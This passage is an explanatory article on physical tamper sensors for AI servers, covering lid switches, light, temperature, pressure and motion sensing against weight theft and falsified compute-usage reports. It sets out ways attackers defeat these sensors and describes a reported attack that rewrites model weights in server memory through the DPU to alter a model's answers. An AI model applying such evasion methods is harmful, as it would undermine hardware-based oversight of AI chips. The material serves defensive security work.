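# Physical tamper sensors for servers that hold AI chips

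## What tamper sensing protects in an AI server

A tamper sensor detects physical changes around a piece of equipment, such as light entering a closed case or a lid lifting off its frame, that may mean someone is interfering with it. Burglar alarms, payment terminals and devices that store cryptographic keys have used such sensors for decades. Interest in fitting them to AI servers is newer. Companies want to protect the models on those servers from theft, and some governance researchers want outsiders to be able to trust the hardware's reports of how it is used.

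A sensor's modality is the physical quantity it responds to, such as light, pressure or acceleration. The enclosure is the closed boundary that the sensor monitors, which may surround a single chip, a server, a rack or a whole room.

### From the room down to the chip

An AI data centre is a hall of racks, which are tall metal frames that hold stacks of flat boxes called trays. The important part of a tray is the accelerator, the chip that does the arithmetic for training or running a model. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and NVIDIA designs most of those.

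NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide to its DGX GB200 system describes a typical recent layout. One rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, each one rack unit (about 44 mm) high. Each tray contains four GPUs, two general-purpose processors, solid-state drives and network adapters. Nine more trays contain switches that join all 72 GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range, high-speed connection. The copper NVLink cables run down the back of the rack, beside the bar that supplies power and the pipes that carry coolant.

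Memory sits in several places. For the later GB300 version, NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* lists 1,152 GB of high-bandwidth memory for a tray's four GPUs and another terabyte for its two general-purpose processors. The high-bandwidth memory is in stacks beside the processor inside each chip package. The drives are separate parts.

Each tray also contains small computers that manage it. The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets staff monitor and restart the machine over a separate management network. The data processing unit (DPU) takes over networking, storage and some security work from the main processors. Some AI servers look different. NVIDIA's DGX B300, for example, is a single box ten rack units high that draws about 14 kW.

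### What physical access puts at risk

The most valuable contents of an AI server are the model's weights, which RAND, a research institute, describes as the learnable parameters that encode the model's core capabilities. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), frontier weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and are easy to use once stolen. A file of a terabyte or so is hard to send out over a network unnoticed, but its size protects it much less against a thief with physical access, because a single cache drive in a GB200 tray holds 3.84 TB and fits in a pocket.

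Encryption can make a stolen drive useless without the keys, which gives attackers a reason to steal the keys. A device also uses keys to prove its identity, so anyone who extracts one can forge messages from that device.

A third target, the machine's reports about its own use, is still mostly hypothetical. *Part II* of a proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls for a processor beside the accelerator, inside a tamper-protected enclosure, to check how the owner uses the accelerator. Someone who wanted to hide a large training run could then try to reset the counter of computations, or add devices that secretly connect two clusters that are supposed to be separate. The attacker, who may be the machine's owner, aims to falsify its reports rather than take anything.

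### Who might tamper

A thief may need to compromise only one device to steal a whole model, but Petrie and Aarne point out that someone trying to escape limits on chip use may have to alter thousands or even millions of accelerators. Sensors that would be nearly useless against model theft can therefore still be worth having to enforce those limits.

Insiders have badges and ordinary reasons to be at the rack. In Petrie and Aarne's domestic scenario, a company tries to get around a regulation and involves only a few trusted employees because it fears whistleblowers. These employees can alter only as many devices as the company could plausibly report as lost. Petrie and Aarne compare the scenario to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, but dozens of employees took part in that fraud, so the number of insiders may be larger than they assume.

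Supply-chain attackers tamper with a server before it reaches the data centre. IAPS includes cables, cooling and power systems among the things they might alter. A sensor that first gets power in the data centre cannot detect earlier tampering in a factory or a lorry. To do so, it would need a battery from the moment of assembly. Even a battery-powered sensor fails if the attacker helped to design the enclosure, and Petrie and Aarne worry that a state could influence a design to make it vulnerable to one particular laser attack.

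The hardest case is a state that tampers with its own servers in violation of a treaty. It may assign hundreds of specialists to the work. It also controls the building, the guards and probably the cameras, so a foreign inspector can place little trust in any sensor whose readings the state can alter.

How much discovery these attackers can tolerate matters as much as their skill. A covert adversary fails even if an inspector finds marks of tampering a month later. For checking compliance, Petrie and Aarne therefore consider it enough that nobody can tamper with a large number of devices undetected. The chance of detection rises with the number of devices altered. If each act of tampering independently has a probability *p* of raising an alarm, the chance of catching at least one of *N* acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a poor sensor, at *p* = 0.05, an attacker who alters one server goes undetected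 95% of the time, but one who alters a hundred goes undetected less than 1% of the time. The independence assumption is weak, because a method that defeats one sensor will often defeat every copy of it.

An overt adversary, who does not mind being detected, may be a state that has openly left its treaty or a thief who expects to be across a border by morning. An alarm alone does little to deter such an attacker, so the sensor has to trigger a response that destroys the target's value before the attacker's tools reach it. Petrie and Aarne put the response time of active sensing at closer to milliseconds.

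### A server opened overnight

Suppose a technician with a valid badge slides a compute tray out of its rack at two in the morning, removes the lid, attaches a probe to the board and has the tray running again by four.

Screws with unusual heads, or hard resin over the board, can slow a technician who is tampering with a server. This is called tamper resistance. It delays the work, but a technician working at two in the morning may have plenty of time.

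Tamper evidence is a trace that a later inspection can find, such as the tear left in a seal across the edge of the lid when someone opens the server. The tear does not show when the server was opened or who opened it, and it is useful only if somebody looks for it. Attackers can also beat some seals. Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War designs that had a reputation for being beatable, but doubt that anyone could beat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without detection.

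Tamper detection means noticing interference while it happens. A switch under the server's lid can provide this by changing state when the lid opens, but a powered circuit has to read the switch. Pulling out the tray disconnects that circuit from the rack's supply, so without a battery, any tampering done while the tray is out goes unrecorded.

Tamper response is what the system does after a sensor detects tampering. It may write a log entry, send an alert, lock the machine, erase its keys or permanently disable the hardware. A log entry that nobody reads does not stop a malicious technician. Erasing the keys leaves much less for the technician to find with a probe, but a switch that triggers erasure when the server is opened will also erase the keys when an honest colleague replaces a failed drive.

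In one arrangement, each accelerator regularly sends an authenticated "all OK" message, called a heartbeat, and staff investigate any device that misses one. Even a missing signal can then serve as an alarm, so staff would notice both the technician's two-hour gap and a blown fuse.

### A small hole in the wall

A lid switch won't detect an attacker who drills through the side of the enclosure, making a hole just wide enough for a probe. The hole admits little light and hardly disturbs the air inside. The usual defense is a security mesh of fine conductors that covers the enclosure wall, with a circuit that monitors their electrical properties.

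In a simple version, one long track winds back and forth across the wall, and the circuit measures its resistance. If a drill cuts the track, the resistance rises sharply. If a metal drill bit touches two neighbouring stretches of track, it shorts them together and the resistance falls. Other designs measure capacitance, the charge that the conductors hold at a given voltage, which also changes when part of the pattern is removed. A hole narrower than the gap between tracks can miss them altogether. A patient attacker may also expose two points on the track, join them with a wire and then cut out the stretch between them.

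A circuit can also derive the key from the mesh itself, because no two meshes are manufactured with identical electrical properties. This technique is known as a physically unclonable function. Damage to the mesh changes those properties, so the circuit can no longer derive the key. Such an enclosure needs no battery to protect a key while the power is off. However, deriving the key may take seconds, and Petrie and Aarne warn that this could be too slow for some attacks unless active sensing runs alongside. They also list threats that a mesh may not cover, including lasers, radiation, abnormal temperature and deliberate disturbances of the supply voltage, and each of these needs its own sensor.

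### Why an AI server is harder to enclose than a key store

Tamper-sensing meshes are typically used in the hardware security module (HSM), a hardened device that stores cryptographic keys and usually erases them when someone tampers with it. Certification standards exist for HSMs. An AI server is much harder to wrap in a mesh than an HSM.

Size is the first difficulty. A tray 45 cm wide, 80 cm deep and 4.4 cm high has a surface of about 0.83 square metres, and covering it with a single track spaced at half a millimetre would take roughly 1.7 km of conductor. A key-storage card of 15 by 10 by 2 cm would need about 80 metres. These dimensions are illustrative, but a track twenty times as long has far more places where a manufacturing flaw or crack could occur.

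Heat is a bigger problem. An HSM on a plug-in card typically draws a few tens of watts at most, and that heat can escape through a solid casing. A Wccftech comparison lists maximum power for three successive NVIDIA generations as 700, 1,200 and 1,400 W per GPU. NVIDIA originally announced 1,800 W for the next generation, Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports an unofficial figure of 2,300 W, which NVIDIA had not confirmed. A full GB300 rack needs up to 142 kW.

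All of that heat has to cross the enclosure somewhere. If the boundary runs between the chip and its cold plate, the metal plate that cools it, the boundary has to be extremely thin and conduct heat very well. If it runs outside the cold plate, it needs openings for air or coolant. The GB200 tray needs openings for both, because liquid cools its processors while fans blow air over the networking and storage parts. In the GB300, according to Lenovo Press, liquid flows from a coolant distribution unit through a manifold at the rear and quick disconnects to the cold plates. Maintenance staff must be able to reach every one of those joints.

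The data connections need openings too. Each GPU in a GB300 rack exchanges up to 1,800 GB per second over NVLink. The signals leave the tray through rear connectors that engage when staff slide the tray fully into the rack, as NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes for the switch trays of the GB200. A mesh around the tray would stop at those connectors, and an attacker could tap the data beyond them unless the tray encrypted it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic of an older H100 GPU would take about 3% of its computing power, or of its energy and board space. Moving the boundary out to the whole rack avoids much of this, but the mesh must then cover a larger surface, and an attacker who gets through it gains more.

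Fans also shake the tray they cool, which matters for any sensor that detects movement. This problem is shrinking in the newest racks. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a compute tray with no fans. Fan vibration remains a problem in the many older machines and in air-cooled systems such as those built on the DGX B300, which NVIDIA was still presenting as a new design in CRN Asia's *In DeepSeek era, Nvidia fixes on Blackwell Ultra’s AI money-making potential*.

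Repair may be the hardest obstacle, because AI servers break, while an HSM can stay shut for its whole life. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 GPUs, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware issues accounted for 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Treating all 466 as unexpected gives an upper limit of about 363 hardware interruptions, or nearly seven a day. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have one about every 33 days, and a sealed tray of four about every 20 months. Not every fault requires opening the machine, the count leaves out faults that never stopped the job, and newer hardware may fail at a different rate. Still, an operator of this size would have people working on its machines all the time, and each time they opened one for legitimate maintenance, they could set off a false alarm.

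Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare accelerators so that the group can keep working if a few fail. They think this would be easier in a rack like NVIDIA's, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in the grid layout of Google's chips, where one failed device disrupts the routing. Meanwhile, manufacturers are making the hardware easier to access. NVIDIA says the circuit board that replaces the cables in its Vera Rubin tray speeds up servicing. The trays are also hot-swappable, meaning that staff can replace them while the rack is running.

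### Attacks that leave the enclosure untouched

Attackers with the right equipment can infer a chip's keys from its electromagnetic or power emissions without opening anything. A camera might catch a person carrying an antenna, but a mesh would not detect the attack.

Physical sensors are even less able to detect remote attacks. In October 2026, Scripps News carried a CNN report on work by Eclypsium, a hardware-security company that had changed a model's answers by altering its weights in the memory of an NVIDIA platform. In one demonstration, the change greatly raised the model's estimate of the probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, the model's output advised a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches the DPU or the BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and rewrite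 the server's memory directly. The attack takes less than a minute, and the user doesn't notice it.

NVIDIA replied that the scenarios were hypothetical, that the industry already knew about everything in them, and that strong memory-access protection blocks this attack path. Two independent specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN called them credible, and one added that the method is fundamentally the same as in other attacks of this type. In a related talk, *Bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov describes getting past the check on start-up software in NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and attacking the host's memory from there. None of these attacks involves opening a lid or drilling through a wall, so even the best physical sensors would not detect them, whether or not the methods are new.

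Physical sensors may also depend on the parts that such an attacker targets. The BMC is the usual channel for monitoring a server's physical state. If the lid switch reports only through the BMC, an intruder who controls the BMC over the network could suppress the alarm before sending in the technician.

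## Lid switches, light, temperature and pressure sensors

Even when nobody has compromised the BMC, a lid switch signals to it only whether the lid is open or closed. Light, temperature and pressure sensors produce numerical readings, which software has to classify as normal or suspicious.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues, 2025) describes that decision for a system that monitors a computer case with radio waves. The paper treats each measurement as the sum of four parts: a reference taken while the device was intact, drift from harmless causes (including temperature, humidity, vibration and moving fans), the effect of any tampering, and random noise. Measurements from other sensors can be broken down the same way. An alarm threshold has to be above the drift and noise but below the effect of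 tampering, and an AI server's heat and airflow can leave little room between the two.

### Lid switches

A mechanical lid switch has a small plunger or lever that the closed lid holds down. When the lid lifts, a spring pushes it up, which opens or closes an electrical contact. The signal never changes during normal operation.

Engineers can wire a lid switch so that its contact is either closed or open while the lid is on. The *Intrusion Detection Guide* (2026), a tutorial for the open-source BMC software OpenBMC, recommends keeping it closed. The closed contact connects an input pin on the BMC to ground, so the pin reads low. When the lid comes off, the contact opens and a resistor pulls the pin up to 3.3 V. A broken wire or a corroded connector also lets the pin rise, so it looks like an open lid. With the opposite wiring, a broken wire would look like a closed lid and hide real openings.

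With the recommended wiring, every bad connection causes a false alarm. An Intel log guide lists the same message for an opened chassis and a disconnected sensor. A short circuit to ground remains a problem, because the pin then reads low whether the lid is open or closed.

A magnetic switch has a magnet in the lid and a detector on the frame. The detector may be a reed switch (two thin metal strips in a glass tube that touch when a magnet is near) or a Hall sensor (a chip that measures the magnetic field). Neither needs contact with the lid, so there is no plunger to jam or wear out. But the detector responds to any magnet of the right strength, including one an attacker brings. Ladar Levison, who runs an encrypted email service and modified his own servers to resist tampering, discussed a remedy with a co-presenter in the conference talk *Booby Trapping Boxes*. They were still working on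 a small radio tag in the lid that would have to answer a challenge correctly, so a plain magnet would no longer be enough.

An optical switch pairs a light-emitting diode (LED) with a light detector. When the lid is closed, a tab on it blocks the beam across a slot, or a reflective patch on it sends the beam back to the detector. This type has no contacts to wear out, but dust can block the beam and the LED needs current. Lit continuously at 1 mA, an LED would empty a 220 mAh coin cell in about nine days. Lighting it only in short pulses would make the cell last longer. A reed or mechanical switch needs only the tiny current that the circuit uses to read it.

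The ordinary false triggers are mechanical. Oracle's manual for the Sun Server X2-4, an older machine, lists a misaligned switch and a badly seated cover as possible triggers, along with a removed cover. Lenovo's *Intrusion switch replacement* describes its switch as a warning that the cover is not properly installed or closed. The X2-4 shuts down abruptly if its cover comes off while the server is running. If an AI server did the same, one loose lid could interrupt a training job across thousands of accelerators.

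Lid switches have an advantage over more sensitive devices because work on neighbouring machines rarely disturbs them. Levison and his co-presenter let their contact switches cut the power at once, but wanted only an alert from sensors that routine work in the rack could set off.

### Latches and logs

A plain switch reports only the lid's current position. On Oracle's machine, the alarm clears when someone refits the cover properly, so a supervisor who checked at nine in the morning would see no alarm even if a technician had left the lid off from two until four that morning.

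A latch holds the alarm until somebody resets it. Redfish, a server management standard maintained by the industry body DMTF, allows alarms with or without a latch. With automatic re-arming, the status returns to normal when the insecure condition ends, while with manual re-arming a user has to clear it. *intrusionsensor*, a code change by Ly that adds this choice to OpenBMC, lists what each mode reports. Automatic re-arming is the default, so an operator who wants a latch has to select manual re-arming.

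Ly's list also shows the limits of a latch. In manual mode, the status changes to "HardwareIntrusion" at the first opening and stays there when the cover closes and opens again. If staff open a server for a legitimate repair and forget to reset the latch, a malicious opening the following week will therefore go unnoticed. Resetting too early causes a different error. In Ly's test, a reset while the cover was still off returned the status to "Normal", and it stayed normal when the cover closed.

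The chassis alarm in Linux also latches. It stays on until a user writes a zero to a particular file, according to the kernel documentation's *Naming and data format standards for sysfs files*. An insider with administrator rights on the machine could clear it.

An event log is better than a latch because it records each opening separately, with a time. The security guide from HPE (2024), a server maker, describes a management controller that logs an event whenever someone opens or closes the access panel. The controller can also forward alerts by email or to a remote log, which matters if the attacker controls the BMC and can delete the local copy. In a notice about several of its storage servers, HPE explains that closing the cover turns off the amber warning lamp but leaves the alert in the log. EventTracker's *Event ID*, a reference for log messages, lists an entry for a cover that someone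 opened while the system was running and has since replaced. It lists a separate entry for a failed sensor, which avoids the ambiguity in Intel's message.

CryptoLabs' *IPMI Monitor*, a third-party reference, lists a log category for chassis intrusion and enclosure events on NVIDIA's DGX AI servers. The category alone does not show that every tray has a switch to detect intrusion.

### Openings while the power is off

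When staff shut down a server but leave it plugged in, a small standby supply keeps the BMC running, and Oracle's lid switch still works. The switch stops working when they unplug the server. HPE promises monitoring regardless of the server's power state, but doesn't specify whether that includes unplugged servers. If it doesn't, the log will have a gap for any time a compute tray spends unplugged on a technician's bench.

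The *Intrusion Detection Guide* describes a latch made of two logic gates that run on a coin cell. If the lid opens while the server has no power, the latch changes state. At the next start, the BMC reads the latch, logs the event and resets the latch.

Such a circuit must draw very little current. The BMC's internal resistor of about 40 kΩ would draw around 80 µA through a closed switch, enough to empty a 220 mAh cell in less than four months. The guide therefore specifies 10 MΩ resistors, which draw about 0.3 µA each. It allows less than 5 µA for the whole latch, and at 5 µA the cell would last about five years.

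An attacker might remove the battery first. To detect this, the guide has the BMC store a random number in memory powered only by the battery. If the number is missing at the next start, someone has removed the battery or it has run down. These measures are sensible, but there is little evidence for them. The guide's tests ran in an emulator, and it presents the circuit as a reference that still needs checking on real hardware.

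### One panel, not the whole enclosure

Every type of lid switch measures the position of one panel at one point, so it misses drilled holes, a probe inserted through a vent, or an opening cut in the middle of the lid. More switches can cover more panels, and Redfish, for instance, has separate entries for a chassis's front and rear doors. But adding switches can't detect a breach in the metal between the panels, which is what a security mesh is for.

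Another weakness is that the factory switch is in a known place on every server of a given model, as Levison and his co-presenter complained. They put their own switches elsewhere and mixed contacts that open with contacts that close, so that someone who had studied one machine could not be sure how the next one worked.

### Light

A light sensor is usually a photodiode, a piece of silicon in which light releases electric charge, producing a current proportional to the light. In a closed, opaque box with no lamps, the current is almost zero. Lifting the lid in a lit room increases it by a factor of thousands. Few other sensors show such a large difference in signal between normal operation and tampering.

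Halak, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning*, put a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, in an opaque box with sensors for light, temperature, pressure, humidity and movement. When they lifted the lid, the light sensor triggered and the system responded. They regard light sensing as the last layer of protection, in case someone has already defeated everything else. When they plotted the readings from their four kinds of attack, those from heating, freezing and drilling were close together, while those from opening the lid were separate, probably because of the sudden light.

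The box could be dark inside because its small computer needed little cooling, but an air-cooled AI server has vents that let in light. If the front of a tray is 45 cm wide and 4.4 cm high, and a third of it is open for air, the openings total 66 square centimetres. A drilled hole 3 mm across has an area of 0.07 square centimetres, so in equally bright surroundings it would admit about a thousandth as much light as the vents. The light through the vents also changes when someone walks past, opens the rack door or switches on the aisle lights. A light sensor with a threshold high enough to ignore these changes would still detect a lifted lid, but it would miss the drilled hole.

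Status LEDs on circuit boards, drives and network ports inside the case also add to the background light, and many of them blink. Redfish lets an operator turn on or blink a chassis's indicator lamp over the network, and some of that light may reach the inside. Engineers can cover the lamps, or record the normal light pattern and look for departures from it. They can also block unnecessary openings. Levison and his co-presenter replaced the perforated covers on unused rear slots with solid ones, since air could still leave through the power supply. For the remaining vents, a bent channel can let air through and stop most of the light, but it also makes the fans work harder.

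The main weakness of a light sensor is that it may not detect an attacker who works in the dark. A photodiode that also responds to infrared, as plain silicon does, will still detect an attacker who uses an infrared lamp and a night-vision camera. Halak and colleagues recorded infrared and visible light separately. Parts inside the server can also shade the sensor, so a full tray may need several.

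A sensor in storage or transit needs only a small battery, because the circuit can sleep and take a reading every second or so. A light sensor may work best in transit, when the fans are off, the status lamps are dark, and the packaging covers the vents.

Liquid cooling can make the inside of a running server darker by reducing the need for air vents. NVIDIA could in principle close most of the openings in its fanless Vera Rubin tray, leaving only those for coolant, power and data. The GB200 still has fans, and light enters through its vents.

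### Temperature

Most electronic thermometers use a component whose electrical behaviour changes with temperature. A thermistor changes resistance, while the voltage across a diode carrying a fixed current falls by about 2 mV per degree of warming. Servers already have many such sensors because overheating damages chips.

Temperature sensors are usually given absolute limits. The standard limits in the Linux kernel documentation are a minimum and a maximum, a critical value beyond each, and, for some chips, an emergency value beyond those. Each limit can have a second value at which the alarm clears, so that the alarm doesn't switch on and off repeatedly when the temperature hovers near the limit. The system can also keep the lowest and highest readings since the last reset, so a short cold spell may leave a trace. These limits are meant to protect hardware, and a machine can stay well within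 them while someone is tampering with it.

A rate-of-change limit sets how fast the temperature may change. Linux has no standard entry for it, so monitoring software has to calculate the rate from successive readings. This kind of limit detects sudden changes sooner than an absolute limit does, but it misses slow ones. Suppose a tray is at 25 °C, with absolute limits at 0 and 60 °C and a rate limit of 10 °C per minute. A freezing spray that cools a part by 5 °C per second breaks the rate limit almost at once, but takes five seconds to reach the lower absolute limit. If someone warms the tray by half a degree per minute, the temperature crosses the upper absolute limit after 70 minutes without ever breaking the rate limit.

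Halak and colleagues tested slow heating by gradually raising the air temperature to about 60 °C. Their system correctly reported normal conditions at the start and an attack at the end. They did not report the point at which the classification changed, which an engineer would need to know to judge how much warming would go undetected.

A chip heated beyond its rated temperature makes errors, and an attacker can use errors in an encryption calculation to work out the key. Cold can also help an attacker, because it preserves the contents of memory. Dynamic memory (DRAM), the main memory of most computers, stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away and needs constant refreshing. Cold slows the leak, and Halak and colleagues note that chilled memory can keep its contents for several minutes after the power goes off. For static memory, a faster type that needs no refreshing, they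 say an attacker may have to cool it to about −20 °C to preserve its contents.

Cutting the power is therefore a poor response to sudden cold, because the keys stay in the chilled memory, where the attacker can read them. The system has to overwrite them while it still has power. Halak and colleagues' prototype did this when tested with an aerosol that cools to −51 °C. Its temperature sensors were rated only for −40 to 85 °C, but that was enough, because a falling temperature crosses any sensible alarm limit long before −40 °C. In an AI server, a cold plate covers the GPUs and the high-bandwidth memory beside them, so a spray would probably reach other memory on the board more easily.

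Cold also weakens batteries. It slows the chemical reactions in a coin cell, which raises the cell's internal resistance and lowers its voltage under load. If the tamper circuit depends on that cell, an attacker may be able to disable the sensors by chilling it. A cold alarm should therefore trigger while the battery still has more voltage than the circuit needs, and staff should check for tampering if an unexpectedly cold machine gives a low-battery warning.

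Temperature sensors can miss many kinds of tampering because the temperature barely changes. A thermometer probably won't detect a technician opening a cold, unplugged tray, which a lid switch would catch. Cooling one chip may also have no effect on a sensor ten centimetres away. False triggers have ordinary causes, such as a failed fan, a blocked filter, a fault in the building's cooling, or a winter delivery from an unheated lorry. The Linux standard has a separate flag for a broken sensor, so software can ignore a reading caused by a disconnected diode.

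### When a training job looks like an attack

AI servers add a false trigger of their own, because their power use swings so widely. The air passing through a server warms by its power divided by the air's density, heat capacity and flow rate:

ΔT = *P* / (ρ × *c* × *Q*)

An air-cooled machine that draws 14 kW at full load, about as much as a DGX B300, warms the air passing through it by about 23 °C if its fans move half a cubic metre per second (assuming an air density of 1.2 kg per cubic metre and a heat capacity of 1,005 joules per kilogram per degree). If the machine idles at 3 kW with the same airflow, it warms the air by 5 °C. The exhaust air therefore warms by about 18 °C when a job starts and cools by the same amount when the job stops. If either change takes a minute, it breaks the 10 °C limit in the earlier example.

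Real fans speed up under load and reduce the temperature swing, but only after a delay. Liquid cooling doesn't eliminate the swing either. A tray that puts 5.6 kW of heat into water flowing at six litres per minute warms the water by about 13 °C.

A wider limit would stop the false alarms but would miss slower attacks. A better method is to predict the temperature from the server's power use, fan speed and incoming air, and raise an alarm only when the reading departs from the prediction. Linux already provides standard entries for power and fan readings. Levison and his co-presenter used a rough version of this method, looking for drops in airflow and for temperature rises that their own hardware didn't explain. However, the owner can manipulate the prediction's inputs by controlling the workload and the cooling, and could disguise tampering by running a heavy job at the same time.

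### Pressure in a sealed box

A pressure sensor contains a thin silicon membrane that bends when the pressure on its two sides differs. The bending changes the resistance of tiny resistors in the membrane. In an absolute sensor, one side faces a vacuum, so the sensor measures the actual air pressure. In a differential sensor, each side is open to a different place, and the sensor measures the pressure difference between them.

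An absolute pressure sensor can detect a hole in a sealed box, because a hole lets the inside pressure move towards the outside pressure. But the inside pressure also changes with temperature. Air sealed at 25 °C and 101.3 kPa, normal pressure at sea level, reaches about 108.1 kPa when it warms to 45 °C. An alarm set to trigger at a 5 kPa change would go off even though nobody had touched the box.

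Dividing the pressure by the absolute temperature, which is measured from −273.15 °C, corrects for temperature changes. This ratio stays constant for a fixed amount of air in a fixed volume.

| State of the box | Temperature | Pressure | Pressure ÷ absolute temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | 25 °C | 101.3 kPa | 0.340 kPa/K |
| Sealed, now warm | 45 °C | 108.1 kPa | 0.340 kPa/K |
| Breached while warm | 45 °C | 101.3 kPa | 0.318 kPa/K |
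| Breached while cool | 25 °C | 101.3 kPa | 0.340 kPa/K |
| Filled to a higher pressure | 25 °C | 120.0 kPa | 0.402 kPa/K |
| Filled to a higher pressure, then breached | 25 °C | 101.3 kPa | 0.340 kPa/K |

A breach at 45 °C lowers the ratio by about 6%, but one at 25 °C doesn't change it, because the pressures inside and outside are already equal and no air flows. When the box later warmed, the ratio would fall and reveal the hole, unless the attacker had already resealed it.

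Engineers avoid this by filling the box to a pressure above or below room pressure. A breach at 25 °C then lowers the ratio by about 16% if the box was filled to 120 kPa, or raises it by about 27% if it was filled to 80 kPa. The inside and outside pressures still match at one temperature, but it moves to about −21 °C for the 120 kPa box and 104 °C for the 80 kPa box. An attacker who brought the box to that temperature before drilling should set off an ordinary temperature alarm.

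Detection can take only seconds. If the box holds ten litres of air at 120 kPa and someone drills a hole 1 mm across, the ratio falls by 5% in roughly seven seconds. That leaves time to erase keys before anyone can do much through the hole, but it is thousands of times slower than the milliseconds Petrie and Aarne want from active sensing. The air also escapes more slowly if the drill bit or probe plugs the hole.

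Slow leaks are the main source of false alarms, because the excess pressure in the 120 kPa box decays over time. To keep the ratio within 5% for five years, the seal has to leak slowly enough that the excess would take about 13 years to fall to 37% of its starting value. Temperature errors also matter. If a sudden change in workload warms the air by 10 °C before the thermometer responds, the ratio appears to rise by about 3%, which is more than half of the 5% margin.

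The method may not work for a whole tray because the lid is too large. An excess pressure of 18.7 kPa on a lid of 45 by 80 cm pushes outward with a force equal to the weight of nearly 700 kg. A sheet-metal lid would bulge, which would change the volume and therefore the ratio. On a key-storage card of 15 by 10 cm, the force equals the weight of about 29 kg, which a solid casing can bear. Every repair would also break the seal, so someone would have to refill the box and test it again.

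This method is well suited to battery power. The box holds its pressure whether or not the server is running, so a small circuit that takes occasional readings can protect the server in storage and in transit. It is uncertain how well this would work in practice. Halak and colleagues had a pressure sensor in their box but reported no result for pressure alone, so the case for the method rests on calculation.

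### Pressure in an air-cooled server

An air-cooled server can't hold a pressure of its own because the cooling air connects its inside to the room. The only pressure to monitor is the small difference that the fans create along the airflow path. If that difference is 200 pascals between the front and the rear, it is 0.2% of atmospheric pressure, and a change in the weather can shift atmospheric pressure by ten times as much. An absolute sensor would therefore mostly record the weather, which doesn't affect a differential sensor with one side at each end of the path.

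Removing the lid gives the air an easier route, which lowers the pressure difference. Slowing the fans also lowers it, because the pressure they produce rises roughly with the square of their speed. At half speed, a difference of 200 pascals falls to about 50. Dividing the difference by the square of the fan speed gives a steadier figure, much as dividing pressure by temperature does for the sealed box.

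This method can't detect small holes. With 66 square centimetres of vents, a 3 mm hole changes the pressure difference by about 0.2%, or 0.4 pascals, which would be too small to distinguish from the fans' turbulence. Dust in a filter, a dead fan, an open rack door or a missing neighbouring tray can change the reading far more. The method also doesn't work when the fans stop, even if the sensor has a battery, because there is then no pressure difference to measure.

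Most of these difficulties come from the airflow, and liquid cooling reduces it. Lenovo Press notes that water cooling in its GB300 rack eliminates the power drawn by fans in the enclosure and greatly reduces the air movement that the room needs. With little or no airflow, a differential sensor has nothing useful to measure, but a sealed compartment becomes possible, at least around a small part of the tray. The hardware chapter of NVIDIA's DGX GB200 user guide (2025) has a section on leak detection. A leak sensor protects the equipment from water, and it might also detect a clumsy attempt to open a coolant joint. A careful attacker could avoid spilling any coolant, because quick disconnects close as they are separated.

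### The four sensors compared

| Sensor | Detects | Misses | Ordinary false triggers | Air-cooled server | Liquid-cooled server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lid switch | A panel lifting or badly seated | Holes in the walls, probes through vents, openings without power unless it has a battery latch | Maintenance, misalignment, loose cover, broken wire | Good | Good |
| Light | An open lid in a lit room, large holes in a dark enclosure | Work in darkness, small or shaded holes | Room lights, torches, status lamps | Fair for open lids, poor for holes | Good if the tray has no fans or vents, otherwise as for air cooling |
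| Temperature | Freezing, strong heating, some cooling disturbances | Most openings and drilling, cooling far from the sensor | Workload swings, fan or coolant faults, cold transport | Fair if software allows for power use and fan speed | Fair if software allows for power use and coolant flow |
| Pressure | A hole in a sealed box, or a lid removed from a running air-cooled server | Breaches at equal pressure; in an air-cooled server, small holes and anything done with the fans off | Slow leaks and temperature errors in a sealed box; dust, fan faults and open doors in an airflow path | Differential only, and weak | Possible for small sealed compartments, difficult for a whole tray |

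## Inertial sensors, motion detectors and cameras

A thief can slide a tray out of its rack without lifting the lid or letting light in, so lid switches and light sensors may not detect the theft. Detecting it requires a sensor that responds to movement.

The term "motion sensor" covers two devices. An inertial sensor sits on the equipment and measures its movement. A motion detector is mounted in the room or the rack and responds to people moving nearby. A technician who clips a probe to a circuit board without shifting the tray will probably trigger a motion detector but not an inertial sensor. A camera can record both the person and the equipment, but a person or a program then has to interpret the images.

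### Accelerometers and gyroscopes

An accelerometer chip contains a tiny silicon mass on springs. When the chip accelerates, the mass lags behind, and a circuit measures the displacement as a change in capacitance. Most chips measure acceleration along three perpendicular axes. The readings are usually in g, the acceleration due to gravity at the Earth's surface (about 9.8 metres per second squared). Gravity pulls on the mass too, so an accelerometer at rest reads 1 g along the vertical.

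An accelerometer is a sensitive tilt gauge. Lifting one end of a level 80 cm tray by 1.4 cm tilts it by one degree. This changes the accelerometer's sideways reading from zero to about 0.017 g, while the vertical reading changes by only 0.00015 g. Software that detects tilt should therefore use the sideways axes.

Turning a rack on its castors doesn't change the direction of gravity relative to the rack, so tilt readings don't reveal the turn, but a gyroscope can detect it. A gyroscope contains a small vibrating mass that swings slightly to one side when the sensor rotates, by an amount that depends on the speed of rotation. Software has to add up the speed over time to find the angle, and small errors add up too, so an error of 0.01° per second becomes 36° in an hour. A gyroscope is therefore good at detecting a turn as it happens but poor at showing later which way the rack faces.

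### Thresholds and slow movements

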